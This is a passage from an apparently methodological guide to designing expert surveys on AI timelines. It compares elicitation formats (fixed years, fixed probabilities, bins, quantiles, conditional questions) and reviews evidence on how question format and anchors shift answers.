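The 90 percent question causes trouble because some respondents' cumulative probability never reaches 90 percent. ESPAI's form only had a box for entering a number of years, and some typed "never" or "infinity" into it. Grace and colleagues recoded these answers as 100,000,000 years. A "never" button, like the one Müller and Bostrom provided, is simpler.

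Other respondents typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of the number of years from now, such as 10. Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023 from any answer between 2000 and 3000. The form could prevent this mistake by showing the matching calendar year as the respondent types. It should also check that the years do not decrease as the probability rises. It should accept zero, because ESPAI repeats old tasks whether or not AI can already do them.

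Both formats are quick because respondents give only three numbers for each milestone. AI Impacts estimated that the median respondent would need about 15 minutes for the whole 2022 survey, or roughly two minutes for each of its seven parts. People who are given years put the milestone later than people who are given probabilities, even though both formats collect three points on the same curve and ought to be interchangeable.

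### Bins and balls

In the bin format, the respondent divides 100 percent among ranges that cover every possibility:

> When will high-level machine intelligence first exist? Divide 100 percent among these answers: by the end of 2030; 2031 to 2036; 2037 to 2046; 2047 to 2066; after 2066; never.

The researcher enters 10, 15, 25, 25, 10 and 15. Adding these from the left gives 10, 25, 50, 75 and 85 percent, so this form recovers every point she had in mind. It does so partly because it has six boxes instead of three, and partly because it separates "after 2066" from "never".

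Economists have long used bins in surveys of professional forecasters. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) concentrates on two of these surveys, one American and one run by the European Central Bank. Both collect a single best forecast as well as the probabilities, which helps to catch errors, since a forecaster whose best forecast falls in a bin they gave no probability has probably made a mistake. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses bins with ordinary households in its Survey of Consumer Expectations. Manski contrasts that survey's inflation questions with those in the older Michigan survey, which ask for a single prediction.

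AI surveys tend to use this format for outcomes that have no natural scale. ESPAI asks for the probabilities of five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad, and shows a running total underneath. LEAP asks respondents to divide their probability among levels of technological importance that AI might reach by 2040.

When respondents divide 100% among date bins, software can require the numbers to total 100 before they continue. The cumulative probability cannot fall over time, because no bin can hold less than zero, so this format prevents the error that 196 ESPAI respondents made. It takes more work, because there are more boxes to fill and anyone who raises one number has to lower another. The choice of bins may also suggest to respondents which dates are reasonable. The software should query an empty bin between two filled ones but still allow it, since someone may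 believe that the milestone will come either soon through present methods or much later through methods that nobody has invented.

The economists Adeline Delavande and Susann Rohwedder tried a more visual version for internet surveys, in which respondents place balls in the bins. With 20 balls, the instruction could be:

> Each ball stands for a 5 percent chance. Put more balls in the periods when you think high-level machine intelligence is more likely to arrive.

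The researcher places 2, 3, 5, 5, 2 and 3 balls. She does no arithmetic, because the probabilities add up to 100 percent once she has placed every ball, and she can see the shape of her forecast in the piles. But each ball is worth 5 percent, so a person who sees a 1 percent chance of the milestone by 2030 has to report either 0 or 5 percent. A hundred balls would allow steps of 1 percent, but few people would want to place that many.

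### Quantiles of a measured quantity

For a benchmark score, a survey can fix the date and ask about the score. LEAP usually asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. A question in this format might read:

> Consider the best FrontierMath score that any AI model will have achieved by 1 January 2031. What score do you think it has a 25 percent chance of not exceeding? What are your answers for 50 percent and 75 percent?

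The answers describe the spread of scores at one date instead of the spread of dates for one milestone, but there is a direct link between the two. Let *M*(*t*) be the best score up to date *t*, and let *T* be the date on which some model first reaches a score of *s*. A best score to date can't go down, so *T* is no later than *t* exactly when *M*(*t*) is at least *s*. The two events therefore have the same probability:

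P(*T* ≤ *t*) = P(*M*(*t*) ≥ *s*).

Suppose a respondent gives quartiles of 40, 55 and 70 percent for the score at the start of 2028, and 60, 75 and 90 percent for the start of 2031. If the milestone is a score of 70 percent, the respondent gives it a 25 percent chance by the start of 2028 and between a 50 and 75 percent chance by the start of 2031, so the median date lies between the two. The same six numbers give part of a curve for any other score, so nobody has to decide in advance which score counts as the milestone.

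The research organisation METR tracks the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured in hours of expert human work. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about this measure in two ways, once with the task length fixed and once with the date fixed. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that AI would succeed on 80 percent of eight-hour tasks by 2030. Asked for the longest task length at that success rate by the end of 2026, the median expert said 3.4 hours.

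Quartiles (the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles) describe the middle of a distribution well but give little information about its ends. Half of each respondent's probability lies below the 25% quantile or above the 75% quantile, and Murphy and colleagues warn that their estimates may be less reliable there. If a survey's readers are concerned about unlikely outcomes, it should also ask for the 5% and 95% quantiles.

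LEAP respondents can type their answers or drag points on a chart of past values, with an explanation of quantiles alongside. The form rejects impossible scores and quantiles in the wrong order. Some errors still get through when people edit their forecasts later. The institute then moves impossible values to the nearest limit and drops answers whose quantiles are out of order. It also raises any FrontierMath forecast below 19 percent, since a model had already scored that much. These corrections affect less than 1 percent of forecasts.

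The median expert spent 44 minutes on each LEAP survey. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, so that is about eight minutes per question, which includes reading the background and writing out reasons as well as giving the quantiles. The forecasters with strong records took about twice as long.

### An experiment with bins and quantiles

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, tested two of these formats on 1,147 people recruited online. The participants answered forecasting questions in five surveys, sometimes with bins and sometimes with quantiles. One question was about the value of the US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. The bin version had five ranges, from under 80 roubles to 95 or more, and participants moved sliders until the total reached 100. In the quantile version, they gave the exchange rates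 at their 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

Quantiles were much better at showing who forecast well:

| Measure | Bins | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy in those two surveys explained by accuracy in the three between | 17% | 66% |
| Consistency across the six questions in a set (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect) | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |

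Simulated forecasts suggested why. When the outcome is close to what most people expected, bin scores are too similar to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones reliably. When the outcome is far from what they expected, a poor forecaster who put all their probability on an extreme bin can get a perfect score by luck.

But quantiles were harder to understand. Some participants entered their five values in descending order. Others entered values that rose and then fell, perhaps because they were trying to draw a bell curve. The full paper, also called *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, reports that errors and signs of confusion were more frequent with quantiles than with bins.

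For a survey of AI researchers, the experiment supports quantiles mainly when the organisers want to identify the best forecasters. It does not show that quantiles produce more accurate distributions, because Zhu and colleagues scored the two formats with different formulas. Their participants also did not forecast the date of a milestone. AI researchers may find quantiles easier than the general public does, but the mistakes in ESPAI are a reason not to assume so. A quantile form should at least check that the answers are in the right order before accepting them, and a practice question would help.

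### A milestone that may never come

With fixed years or fixed probabilities, analysts can't tell how much of a respondent's remaining probability means "late" and how much means "never".

It is clearer to ask first whether the milestone will happen and then when:

> What is the chance that high-level machine intelligence will exist before 2100? Assuming that it will, by what years does the chance that it exists reach 25, 50 and 75 percent?

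LEAP's 2026 question about AGI had this structure. Treat its median answers as those of one hypothetical person, who gives AGI an 80 percent chance before 2100. Let *p* be the chance that the event happens before 2100, and let *G*(*t*) be the chance that it has happened by year *t*, supposing that it does happen before 2100. The overall chance by year *t* is then

*F*(*t*) = *p* × *G*(*t*).

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
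|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises in a straight line from 40 percent in 2050 to 60 percent in 2065, it reaches 50 percent in about 2057. Including the person's doubt that AGI will come this century therefore moves the median about seven years later. A headline that gives 2050 as the date by which this person thinks AGI is as likely as not would be wrong.

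The correction grows quickly as *p* falls. The overall median is the year in which *G* reaches 0.5/*p*, which is 62.5 percent when *p* is 80 percent. When *p* is 60 percent, the median is the year in which *G* reaches 83 percent, well after 2065. When *p* is below 50 percent, there is no median before 2100, however early the "if it happens" dates are.

Software can check that all the dates fall before 2100, since the respondent is supposing that the event happens by then. It can also show the overall chances so the respondent can check whether they look right. The remaining 20 percent covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all, and separating the two requires another question.

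The multiplication works for one person's answers, but it can fail badly for a panel's medians. Suppose three panelists give these answers:

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 18% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40 percent, more than twice the true median of 18 percent. Analysts therefore have to multiply each person's answers before summarising the panel. They can't do this from the published LEAP medians.

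### Conditional questions

A conditional question asks for a forecast assuming that something else happens. Examples are the "when" part of the AGI question and ESPAI's question on high-level machine intelligence, which respondents must answer assuming no major disruption to science. But ESPAI does not ask how likely such a disruption is, or what respondents would expect if it happened, so nobody can turn its dates into unconditional forecasts.

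Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. They used much the same scenarios as LEAP, describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Each respondent gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each scenario most often, whereas LEAP asked for each scenario's expected share of the vote. Respondents then forecast economic growth and other outcomes, once overall and once assuming each scenario in turn.

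On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast for annual US growth in the late 2040s was 2.5 percent overall and 3.5 percent if progress is rapid. The AI experts' medians were 3.0 and 5.3 percent. The overall forecasts alone would have hidden most of this difference, because a scenario with a 14 percent chance adds only 14 percent of its effect to an overall average. Karger and colleagues also used the conditional answers to find that experts' disagreement about the long-run economy was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less about how fast AI would advance.

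The same method works for a milestone:

> Suppose that AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. What is the chance that high-level machine intelligence will exist by 2040?

If a respondent gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 percent, and puts the chance of the milestone by 2040 at 10, 30 and 80 percent in the three cases, the overall chance should be

(0.40 × 10) + (0.45 × 30) + (0.15 × 80) = 29.5 percent.

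Software can compare this with the respondent's direct answer if the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. With medians, it can only check that the overall median lies between the lowest and highest conditional medians.

Many people fail even the looser test. Karger and colleagues invited experts, but not members of the public, to revise inconsistent answers, then dropped the forecasts that still failed. This left complete and consistent growth forecasts from 64 of 69 economists but only 261 of 401 members of the public. The group medians changed little, but an on-screen warning might have saved many of the lost answers.

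Conditional questions also take a long time to answer. The question on economic growth alone required 16 numbers, eight for each of two periods, and the whole survey took eight hours on average. The answers are easy to misread as estimates of cause and effect. A respondent who forecasts 3.5 percent growth if progress is rapid may think that rapid progress would come with heavy investment or light regulation, which could raise growth in other ways.

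### Matching the format to the purpose

| Purpose | Format | Main risk | Check in the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the chance of a milestone by a date that matters for a decision | Fixed years | Respondents enter separate slices instead of running totals | Probabilities never fall; restate the last answer in words |
| Compare near and distant milestones on one form | Fixed probabilities | No answer for people whose curve stops below 90% | Years never decrease; offer a "never" button |
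| See the shape of each person's distribution | Bins | The ranges suggest an answer | Total is 100%; query empty gaps |
| Survey people who are not used to percentages | Balls in bins | No chances between 0 and 5% with 20 balls | Every ball is in a bin |
| Track a benchmark, or find out who forecasts well | Quantiles of the score at set dates | Respondents misunderstand quantiles | Values rise with the percentage and never fall over time |
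| Forecast a milestone that may never arrive | Chance that it ever happens, then dates if it does | Readers take the "if it happens" median for the overall one | Dates fall before the cut-off; show the overall chances |
| Find out why experts disagree | Conditional questions | Long surveys and inconsistent answers | Overall forecast agrees with the conditional ones |

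## Naming the years or naming the probabilities: why the answers differ

The researcher in the earlier example gives high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of existing within 20 years. If a survey names 20 years, she answers 50 percent. If it names 50 percent, she answers 20 years. Both answers mark the same point on her cumulative distribution, and the same goes for any other pair. If *Q*(*p*) is the year at which her curve *F* reaches probability *p*, then

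*F*(*t*) ≥ *p* exactly when *Q*(*p*) ≤ *t*.

This gives a test for a whole survey if the organisers assign the two formats at random. Apart from random variation, the share of people in one half who give at least a 50 percent chance by 2043 should equal the share in the other half whose 50 percent date is 2043 or earlier, however much the respondents disagree with one another. Likewise, if the median 50 percent date is 20 years away, the median probability for 20 years should be 50 percent.

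### The gap in ESPAI

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of the two formats for the whole survey. The combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence reached 50 percent after 17 years among people who were given probabilities, and after 34 years among those who were given years.

Those figures depend partly on how the analysts combined the answers, but the gap is just as clear in the raw medians that AI Impacts later published. People given probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent had median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, while people given 10, 20 and 40 years had median answers of 10, 30 and 50 percent.

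| Years from 2023 | Median chance, fixed years | Median chance, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | not asked | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | about 23% |
| 20 | 30% | 50% |
| 40 | 50% | about 77% |
| 50 | not asked | 90% |

The two approximate figures are linear interpolations between the neighbouring answers. At every date that can be compared, people who were given years thought the milestone less likely than people who were given probabilities.

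AI Impacts also gives the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers, which show whether the gap extends beyond the typical respondent. If 85 percent of the respondents asked for years put their 10 percent date within 20 years, then 85 percent of those asked for probabilities should give at least a 10 percent chance for 20 years.

| Share of respondents | Chance they give, at least | Within, fixed probabilities | Within, fixed years |
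|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 85% | 10% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 15% | 50% | 7 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

These figures are approximate because people round their answers, but in three of the four rows the wait is exactly twice as long when the survey names the years. A few extreme respondents could not produce this difference, and neither could a badly fitted curve, since the table uses no curves.

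The gap is also large for a milestone that most respondents thought was close. Asked about automating the work of a retail salesperson, about 85 percent of the people given probabilities put their 50 percent date at 2043 or earlier, but only about half of those given years put the probability by 2043 at 50 percent or more. The difference is about 35 points, and with nearly 390 people in each group, random variation would rarely produce one of more than six or seven.

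For the full automation of labor, the most distant milestone, the two formats agree better at low probabilities. When asked for the date by which the chance would reach 10 percent, researchers gave a median of 40 years away. When asked for the chance within 50 years, they gave a median of 10 percent. The gap between the formats is therefore not a simple doubling of every answer.

### The same direction in earlier surveys

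The effect appeared in the first ESPAI survey, in 2016. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that it affected every question about dates in that survey, and that they had also seen it in their pilot studies. They estimated its size by regressing the logarithm of each person's median time to high-level machine intelligence on the question format and personal characteristics. The coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.34, so naming the probabilities shortened the predicted wait by about 29 percent (*e* to the power −0.34 is about 0.71).

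In 2019 another team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, tried both formats on researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their milestone was slightly easier, requiring machines to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reports that naming the probabilities made timelines 57 percent shorter. Theிcorrect figure is 43 percent, because the coefficient was −0.57 and *e* to the power −0.57 is about 0.57, which makes the timelines 57 percent as long. They warn that none of their regression results would survive a correction for the number of things they tested. That would be a good reason to ignore the result if it stood alone, but the ESPAI results point in the same direction.

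Grace and colleagues also found later dates under fixed years in 2022. The margins of error are too wide to establish growth from the figures of 29, 43 and 50 percent for 2016, 2019 and 2023. The 95 percent interval runs from 1 to 49 percent for 2016 and from 17 to 61 percent for 2019, and the 2023 figure compares combined forecasts instead of individual medians.

### A survey in which the curves cross

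These surveys all asked about what AI can do, and offered similar years. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used the same two formats to ask about AI with subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from its own point of view. In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when such a system would exist. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave probabilities for 2024, 2034 and 2100. In the other, they gave years for the usual 10, 50 and 90 percent probabilities.

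The researchers' average probabilities, from curves fitted to each person's answers, were as follows:

| Year | Fixed years | Fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 30% | 15% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% |
| 2040 | 43% | 38% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% |
| 2060 | 54% | 60% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% |

Here, people who were given years thought the event more likely in the near term and less likely in the long term than people who were given probabilities. The two groups' curves cross in the mid-2040s, and the public's curves cross at about the same time. The curves meet close to 50 percent, so a test on the 50 percent dates alone showed no significant difference between the formats (*p* = 0.88).

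The widest gap in the table is at 2030, a year nobody was asked about, so it depends on the curves fitted to people's answers. Dreksler and colleagues tried up to four families of curve for each person and kept the first that passed close enough to all three answers. They dropped the roughly 9 percent of respondents for whom no curve did. On the fixed-years form, the researchers' raw average was 12 percent for 2024 and 34 percent for 2034. A straight line between these gives 25 percent in 2030, so the fitting probably accounts for about five points of the fifteen-point gap. The form did ask about 2034, and the raw 34 percent for that year is still eight points above the fitted figure for the other format. With about 250 researchers on each form, chance could account for five or six points.

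The gap at late dates is visible without fitting curves. Half the researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put their 90 percent date at 2100 or earlier, whereas those who were given years and asked for probabilities gave a median of 70 percent for 2100.

Answers to another question suggest that the fixed-probabilities format is more at fault for the late dates. Respondents to both forms gave the chance that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist. The researchers' average was 29 percent, so their average cumulative distribution should never rise above 71 percent. Under fixed probabilities it reaches 77 percent by 2100 and 90 percent by 2200. Under fixed years it reaches 66 and 76 percent, much closer to what the respondents said they believed. The likely reason is that the fixed-probabilities form had no way to answer "never", so a person who saw a 30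 percent chance of "never" still had to type a year for 90 percent. Dreksler and colleagues suspected that this made the dates too early. They also removed years of 9999 or later before fitting, which would have excluded some people who entered an enormous number to mean "never".

### Testing the explanations

A good explanation should account for both the ESPAI pattern, in which naming the years lowers the probability at every date, and the crossing curves for subjective experience.

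People who are unsure may give probabilities too close to the middle of the scale, but this doesn't explain the ESPAI answers. It would raise low probabilities and lower high ones, so the fixed-years curve would be too flat and would cross the other near 50 percent, as it does for subjective experience. In ESPAI, the median answer for ten years ahead was 10 percent where the other format implies about 23, so the answers were further from the middle. Respondents also used the bottom of the scale for the full automation of labor, where the median answers for 10, 20 and 50 years were 0, 2 and 10 percent.

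The limits of the scale may matter too. A person who means 2 percent can err by 98 points upward but only 2 downward, so careless answers raise a low average and lower a high one. This happened in the survey on subjective experience, where the researchers' median for 2024 was 1 percent but their mean was 12 percent. This effect can't explain the crossing, though, because the medians of the fitted curves also cross. They are 30 percent versus 12 percent in 2034, and 71 percent versus 90 percent in 2100.

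When the question names the probabilities, respondents answer in years, which have no upper limit. This matters mainly for analysing the answers. In ESPAI, the mean 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence was 1,310 years away, compared with a median of 20, because a few people typed enormous numbers. An analyst who averaged the years would conclude that naming the probabilities makes forecasts more than a thousand years later.

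A third possibility is that people dislike writing down distant dates. Typing "300 years" may feel like a joke, whereas 10 percent within 50 years is easy to say. This would make dates too early under fixed probabilities, especially for the 90 percent question, and it fits the late end of both patterns. It fits the early end less well. In ESPAI the 10 percent dates also differ by a factor of two, and nobody should be embarrassed to type 10 years instead of 5. For subjective experience, the early gap runs the other way. Respondents also gave distant dates when they thought the event was distant. For the full automation of labor, the median 90 percent date was 100 years away, and about 15 percent of people put it at 500 years or more.

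The remaining possible explanation is the set of years on the form. Respondents may take these years as a hint about when the event is likely, which is a form of anchoring. In the simplest version, the hint pulls everyone's answers towards the middle of the range. This would have almost no effect for high-level machine intelligence, because the form offered 10, 20 and 40 years, and the median among the other half of respondents, who named the years themselves, was already 20.

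A different version fits better. Perhaps people treat the first date on the list as the early one and give it a low number, then work upwards. Ten years ahead was the first date on ESPAI's form but the second on the form about subjective experience, after "today". If position matters, the answer for ten years should be too low in the first survey and too high in the second, and that is what happened:

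| Ten years ahead | Position on the form | Median, fixed years | Median implied by fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | First | 10% | about 23% |
| Subjective experience | Second | 25% | about 12% |

This is suggestive, but it rests on two surveys that also differed in the event and the wording. The explanation also fails for the full automation of labor. Respondents who were given probabilities put the 50 percent date 70 years away, so 50 years was early by their estimate. Because 50 years was the last date on the form that gave years, the explanation predicts that respondents would assign it too high a probability. Their median answer was 10 percent, while the answers from respondents given probabilities imply about 23 percent. Reluctance to name distant dates could account for this case, and more than one cause may well be at work.

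### An experiment on the years offered

It would be cheap to find out. A survey could give random thirds of its fixed-years group different lists:

- 5, 10 and 20 years
- 10, 20 and 40 years
- 20, 40 and 80 years

All three lists include 20 years, which comes last on the first list, second on the next and first on the third. If position matters, the probability for 20 years should be highest on the first list and lowest on the third. If the probabilities are the same, the years offered don't explain the difference between the two forms, and the fixed-probabilities form may be the cause. To test that form, the organisers could give a random half of its respondents a "never" button, then see whether those without the button give earlier dates for 90 percent probability.

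If the question on high-level machine intelligence drew as many answers as it did in 2023, each list would get about 285. Answers to such questions typically have a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the difference between two lists would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The survey would probably detect a true difference of seven points, which is much smaller than the 20-point gap between the two formats at 20 years.

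### Which format is more accurate?

Knowing why the answers differ would not show which ones to believe. Decision analysts often have to elicit probability distributions from experts, so they have faced the choice between the two methods for longer than AI forecasters have. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) tested both in an experiment. One method fixed a probability, shown on a probability wheel (a disc with a coloured sector), and used participants' comparisons to find the matching value of the uncertain quantity. The other fixed a value and used comparisons to find its probability, as when a survey names the years.

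Fixing the value worked slightly but consistently better. The answers were more often in a logical order, and the estimated points on the distribution were more accurate and more precise. This method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues seems to point the other way, since quantiles identified good forecasters better than bins did. But a format can do that and still be biased, because the best forecasters could rank highest even if it made everybody's dates ten years too early. The bins also had to add up to 100 percent, whereas respondents give running totals on ESPAI's fixed-years form.

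Their participants answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, with the formats swapped, so the data could also show whether one person's answers in the two formats lie on the same curve. ESPAI's data cannot show this, because nobody in ESPAI answered in both formats. News between the two surveys would explain some of the differences, but it should affect participants alike whichever format they answered first.

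Neither experiment asked for the date of something that may never happen, so they offer only modest help. In 2017, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which format gives better forecasts, so they averaged the two. Five years later, Zhang and colleagues were still calling for research on the question. The answers about "never" are a reason to prefer fixed years for the far end of the curve, at least over a fixed-probabilities form with no "never" button. There is no comparable evidence for the next ten or twenty years, which matter more to most readers. The best evidence would come from ESPAI's nearer milestones, because each has forecasts in both formats and analysts can score each format's forecasts separately as the dates pass.

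### Splitting the sample, keeping one format or asking both ways

ESPAI gives half its respondents the fixed-years form and the other half the fixed-probabilities form. This adds no work for respondents and shows how much the answers differ, but halving the sample makes the margin of error for each format about 40 percent wider. Combining the two sets of answers puts the 50 percent date for high-level machine intelligence 24 years away, a date that neither half gave. The combined date depends on the mix, and would have been later if more people had received the fixed-years form. A report on a split sample should therefore print both dates beside the combined one. Readers also need both dates to compare surveys. Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities, so the fair comparison is with the half of ESPAI that did the same.

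The simplest option is to use one format in every round. Everyone's answers then count towards the same estimate, and changes between rounds are easier to interpret. Grace and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities answers to test whether the forecast for high-level machine intelligence had changed between 2022 and 2023, and they found a clear change (*p* = 0.0001). In the combined forecast, the date moved by 13 years. The two formats gave dates 17 years apart in 2023, so switching formats between rounds could have produced a larger shift than a year of rapid AI progress did.

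A survey that uses only one format can't detect the error that format causes. The error is about twofold for high-level machine intelligence and much smaller for a 10 percent chance of full automation, so it could change as a milestone gets closer and distort trends. AI Impacts points out that with fixed years, "in 10 years" meant 2032 in one survey and 2033 in the next, so comparing rounds requires a fitted curve. Naming a calendar year such as 2040 avoids this problem until that year is too close to be useful.

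The third option is to ask each person both ways and show them any conflict. Suppose a respondent gives 20 years as the date for a 50 percent chance, and on the next page gives 30 percent for 20 years. The software could respond:

> You said the chance would reach 50 percent in 20 years. You have now given a 30 percent chance for the same 20 years. Please change whichever answer is further from what you think.

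This is the only one of the three that asks respondents, rather than analysts, to resolve the contradiction. It doubles the answers for each milestone from three to six, and some people will give up. Others will repeat their first answers from memory, which can be mistaken for coherence. Reconciled answers may also be inaccurate.

The organisers should randomise which format comes first and save the first answers before showing respondents where their answers conflict. The first answers then form an ordinary split sample that can be compared with earlier rounds, so adding the second set of questions takes more time but doesn't break continuity. If people who started with years and people who started with probabilities end up with the same dates, the final forecast no longer depends on the format. If their dates still differ, respondents are probably sticking to their first answers.

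A large survey could do this with a random quarter of its respondents. In ESPAI, that would have been about 430 people for high-level machine intelligence, enough to see whether a 17-year gap closes. Splitting a panel of a few hundred people, like LEAP, would leave smaller groups. Such a panel could instead ask everyone both ways when it introduces a milestone, and use a single format from then on.

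## How numbers and examples in the question pull answers

If the years on a form can change the probabilities people give, other numbers in a question may too. A question about an AI milestone may include today's value of some statistic, the best model's score so far, an example answer or an earlier panel's forecasts. Any of these can be an anchor, a number or example that pulls answers towards it. The most useful survey experiments on anchors come from economists, who used questions about household finances and inflation.

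### Why a number might pull

In a typical anchoring experiment, people first say whether the Amazon is longer or shorter than a given length, and then estimate its length. Their estimates end up too close to the given figure. *Consumption and Savings Balances of the Elderly* (Hurd, McFadden and colleagues, 1998) reviews this work and notes that the effect persists even when people know that a random device produced the number. Experts are also affected, as a study of property pricing found. Psychologists have three main explanations, which have different implications for a survey of AI researchers.

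One explanation for anchoring is that people start from the number in the question and adjust it, but stop too soon, at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose someone thinks a milestone could arrive any time between 2035 and 2060. They will answer near 2035 if they start from 2030, and near 2060 if they start from 2080. If this explanation is right, experts resist an anchor only when their range of plausible answers is narrow. The same researcher may have a range of two years for a benchmark score and fifty years for the full automation of labor.

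The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler developed another explanation, based on memory. A person asked whether AI could do a surgeon's job by 2030 tests the idea by recalling facts that fit it, such as recent progress in robotics. If the question says 2100 instead, the same person recalls the obstacles. Those facts are still in mind when the person makes an estimate. Expertise may not help much, because an expert knows more facts that fit the number as well as more that contradict it.

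The remaining explanation is that respondents read the number as a hint. They assume that the survey writers know the subject and chose the number for a reason, so it is sensible to use it. If so, experts should follow the hint only where the survey writers might know more than they do. An AI researcher might ignore a hint about next year's benchmark scores but follow one about electricity use. This explanation cannot easily account for why random numbers also pull answers, although Hurd and McFadden's team suggest that some people look for meaning even in those.

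### The first amount in a question about money

Many people don't know how much they spend each month, or won't say. Interviewers therefore often ask a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is $1,000 or more. After a yes they name a larger amount, and after a no a smaller one, until they have narrowed the amount to a range. This gets far more answers. In a companion survey to the Health and Retirement Study, 64 percent of older Americans gave a usable figure when interviewers asked for one outright. Among those who were asked the yes-or-no questions from the start, 98 percent answered the first one.

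In autumn 1995, Hurd and colleagues randomly varied the first amount in an experiment with 4,855 people. Everyone could end up in any of the same five ranges, so the first amount should have made no difference.

| First amount | Median monthly spending |
|---|---|
| $500 | $886 |
| $1,000 | $1,090 |
| $2,000 | $1,326 |
| $5,000 | $1,455 |

Making the first amount ten times larger raised the median by 64 percent. James Smith, an economist who commented on the study, proposed treating each answer as a mixture of what the respondent believed and what the question suggested. In simplified form,

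answer = belief + *w* × (number in the question − belief),

where *w* is the weight of the number. If all the amounts are in logarithms, the results for spending imply a *w* of about 0.24, so the first amount had nearly a quarter of the weight. Doubling it raised stated spending by about 18 percent.

Smith thought that *w* should shrink when the number is far from anything the respondent finds believable, and the results for savings accounts support him. Median savings were about $12,000 when the first amount was $5,000 or less, and almost $25,000 when it was $50,000. With a first amount of $200,000, the median fell to about $19,500. Few people keep that much in a savings account, so respondents may not have taken the number seriously. In an AI survey, mentioning the year 2060 may therefore bias answers more than mentioning 2500.

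An anchor can also improve answers by accident. A separate and much more detailed survey put median spending in this age group at $1,224 a month, while people who gave their own figure had a median of $1,000. Some of the higher first amounts therefore moved answers closer to the truth. But organisers can't deliberately choose a helpful anchor for an AI milestone, because nobody knows its true date.

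Part of the effect may come from a habit of saying yes. People who tend to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests will end up in higher ranges when the first amount is higher, even if that amount doesn't affect their own estimate. Hurd (1997), in *Anchoring Effects in the HRS*, tested this by asking 7,387 people about the value of their homes. The wording "$100,000 or more?" put about six percentage points fewer people below any given value than a balanced question, "less than $100,000 or more than $100,000?" So yes-saying matters, but the first amount sometimes affected answers to the balanced question too. Van Soest and Hurd, in *Models for Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Consumption Data*, reanalyzed the spending experiment and concluded that anchoring in the first question plays only a minor role once the analysis allows for yes-saying. *The effect of unfolding brackets on the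 quality of wealth data* found only a small and irregular effect of the first amount in the 1998 HRS.

The 64 percent difference is therefore best understood as the combined effect of the number and the wording. Smith also suspected that questions about spending and savings were unusually prone to such effects because they were vague, and people look for clues when they aren't sure what the interviewer wants. That gives little reason to expect smaller effects in AI surveys, since "every task" is vaguer than "everything you spent last month".

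In the house-value experiment, one person in each household had stated the home's value earlier in the interview. The first amount had no consistent effect on these people. It had a moderate effect on their spouses, whose median answer rose from about $92,000 to $100,000 when the first amount was raised from $100,000 to $150,000. The people who had already given a figure probably knew more about the household's finances, but they also only had to remember their earlier answer.

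Anchors can also create false trends. Between the first and second rounds of the HRS, the organisers raised the first amount in the yes-or-no questions about checking and savings accounts from $5,000 to $50,000. The median stayed at $5,000 among people who gave exact figures but doubled to $10,000 among those who answered the yes-or-no questions. People were not randomly assigned to these groups, so a change in who refused to give a figure could explain some of the difference. But if an AI panel updates the current value of a statistic in its questions every round, its organisers could likewise mistake the effect of the new number for a change of mind.

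### Moving and stretching the bins

In the bin format, the range of bins can act as an anchor. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, gave each of 1,301 Americans one of 13 sets of bins in December 2021, when US inflation was about 7 percent. The standard set, used by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has ten bins centred on zero, with open-ended bins for inflation above 12 percent and for prices falling by more than 12 percent. The other sets moved the whole scale, stretched or squeezed it, or changed the number of bins near the middle.

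When Becker and his co-authors moved the scale down by 12 points, nine of the ten bins described falling prices, compared with one when they moved it up by 12 points.

| Scale | Average chance of falling prices | Average inflation forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points lower | 36% | −0.3% |
| Standard | 9% | 5.6% |
| 12 points higher | 3% | 8.2% |

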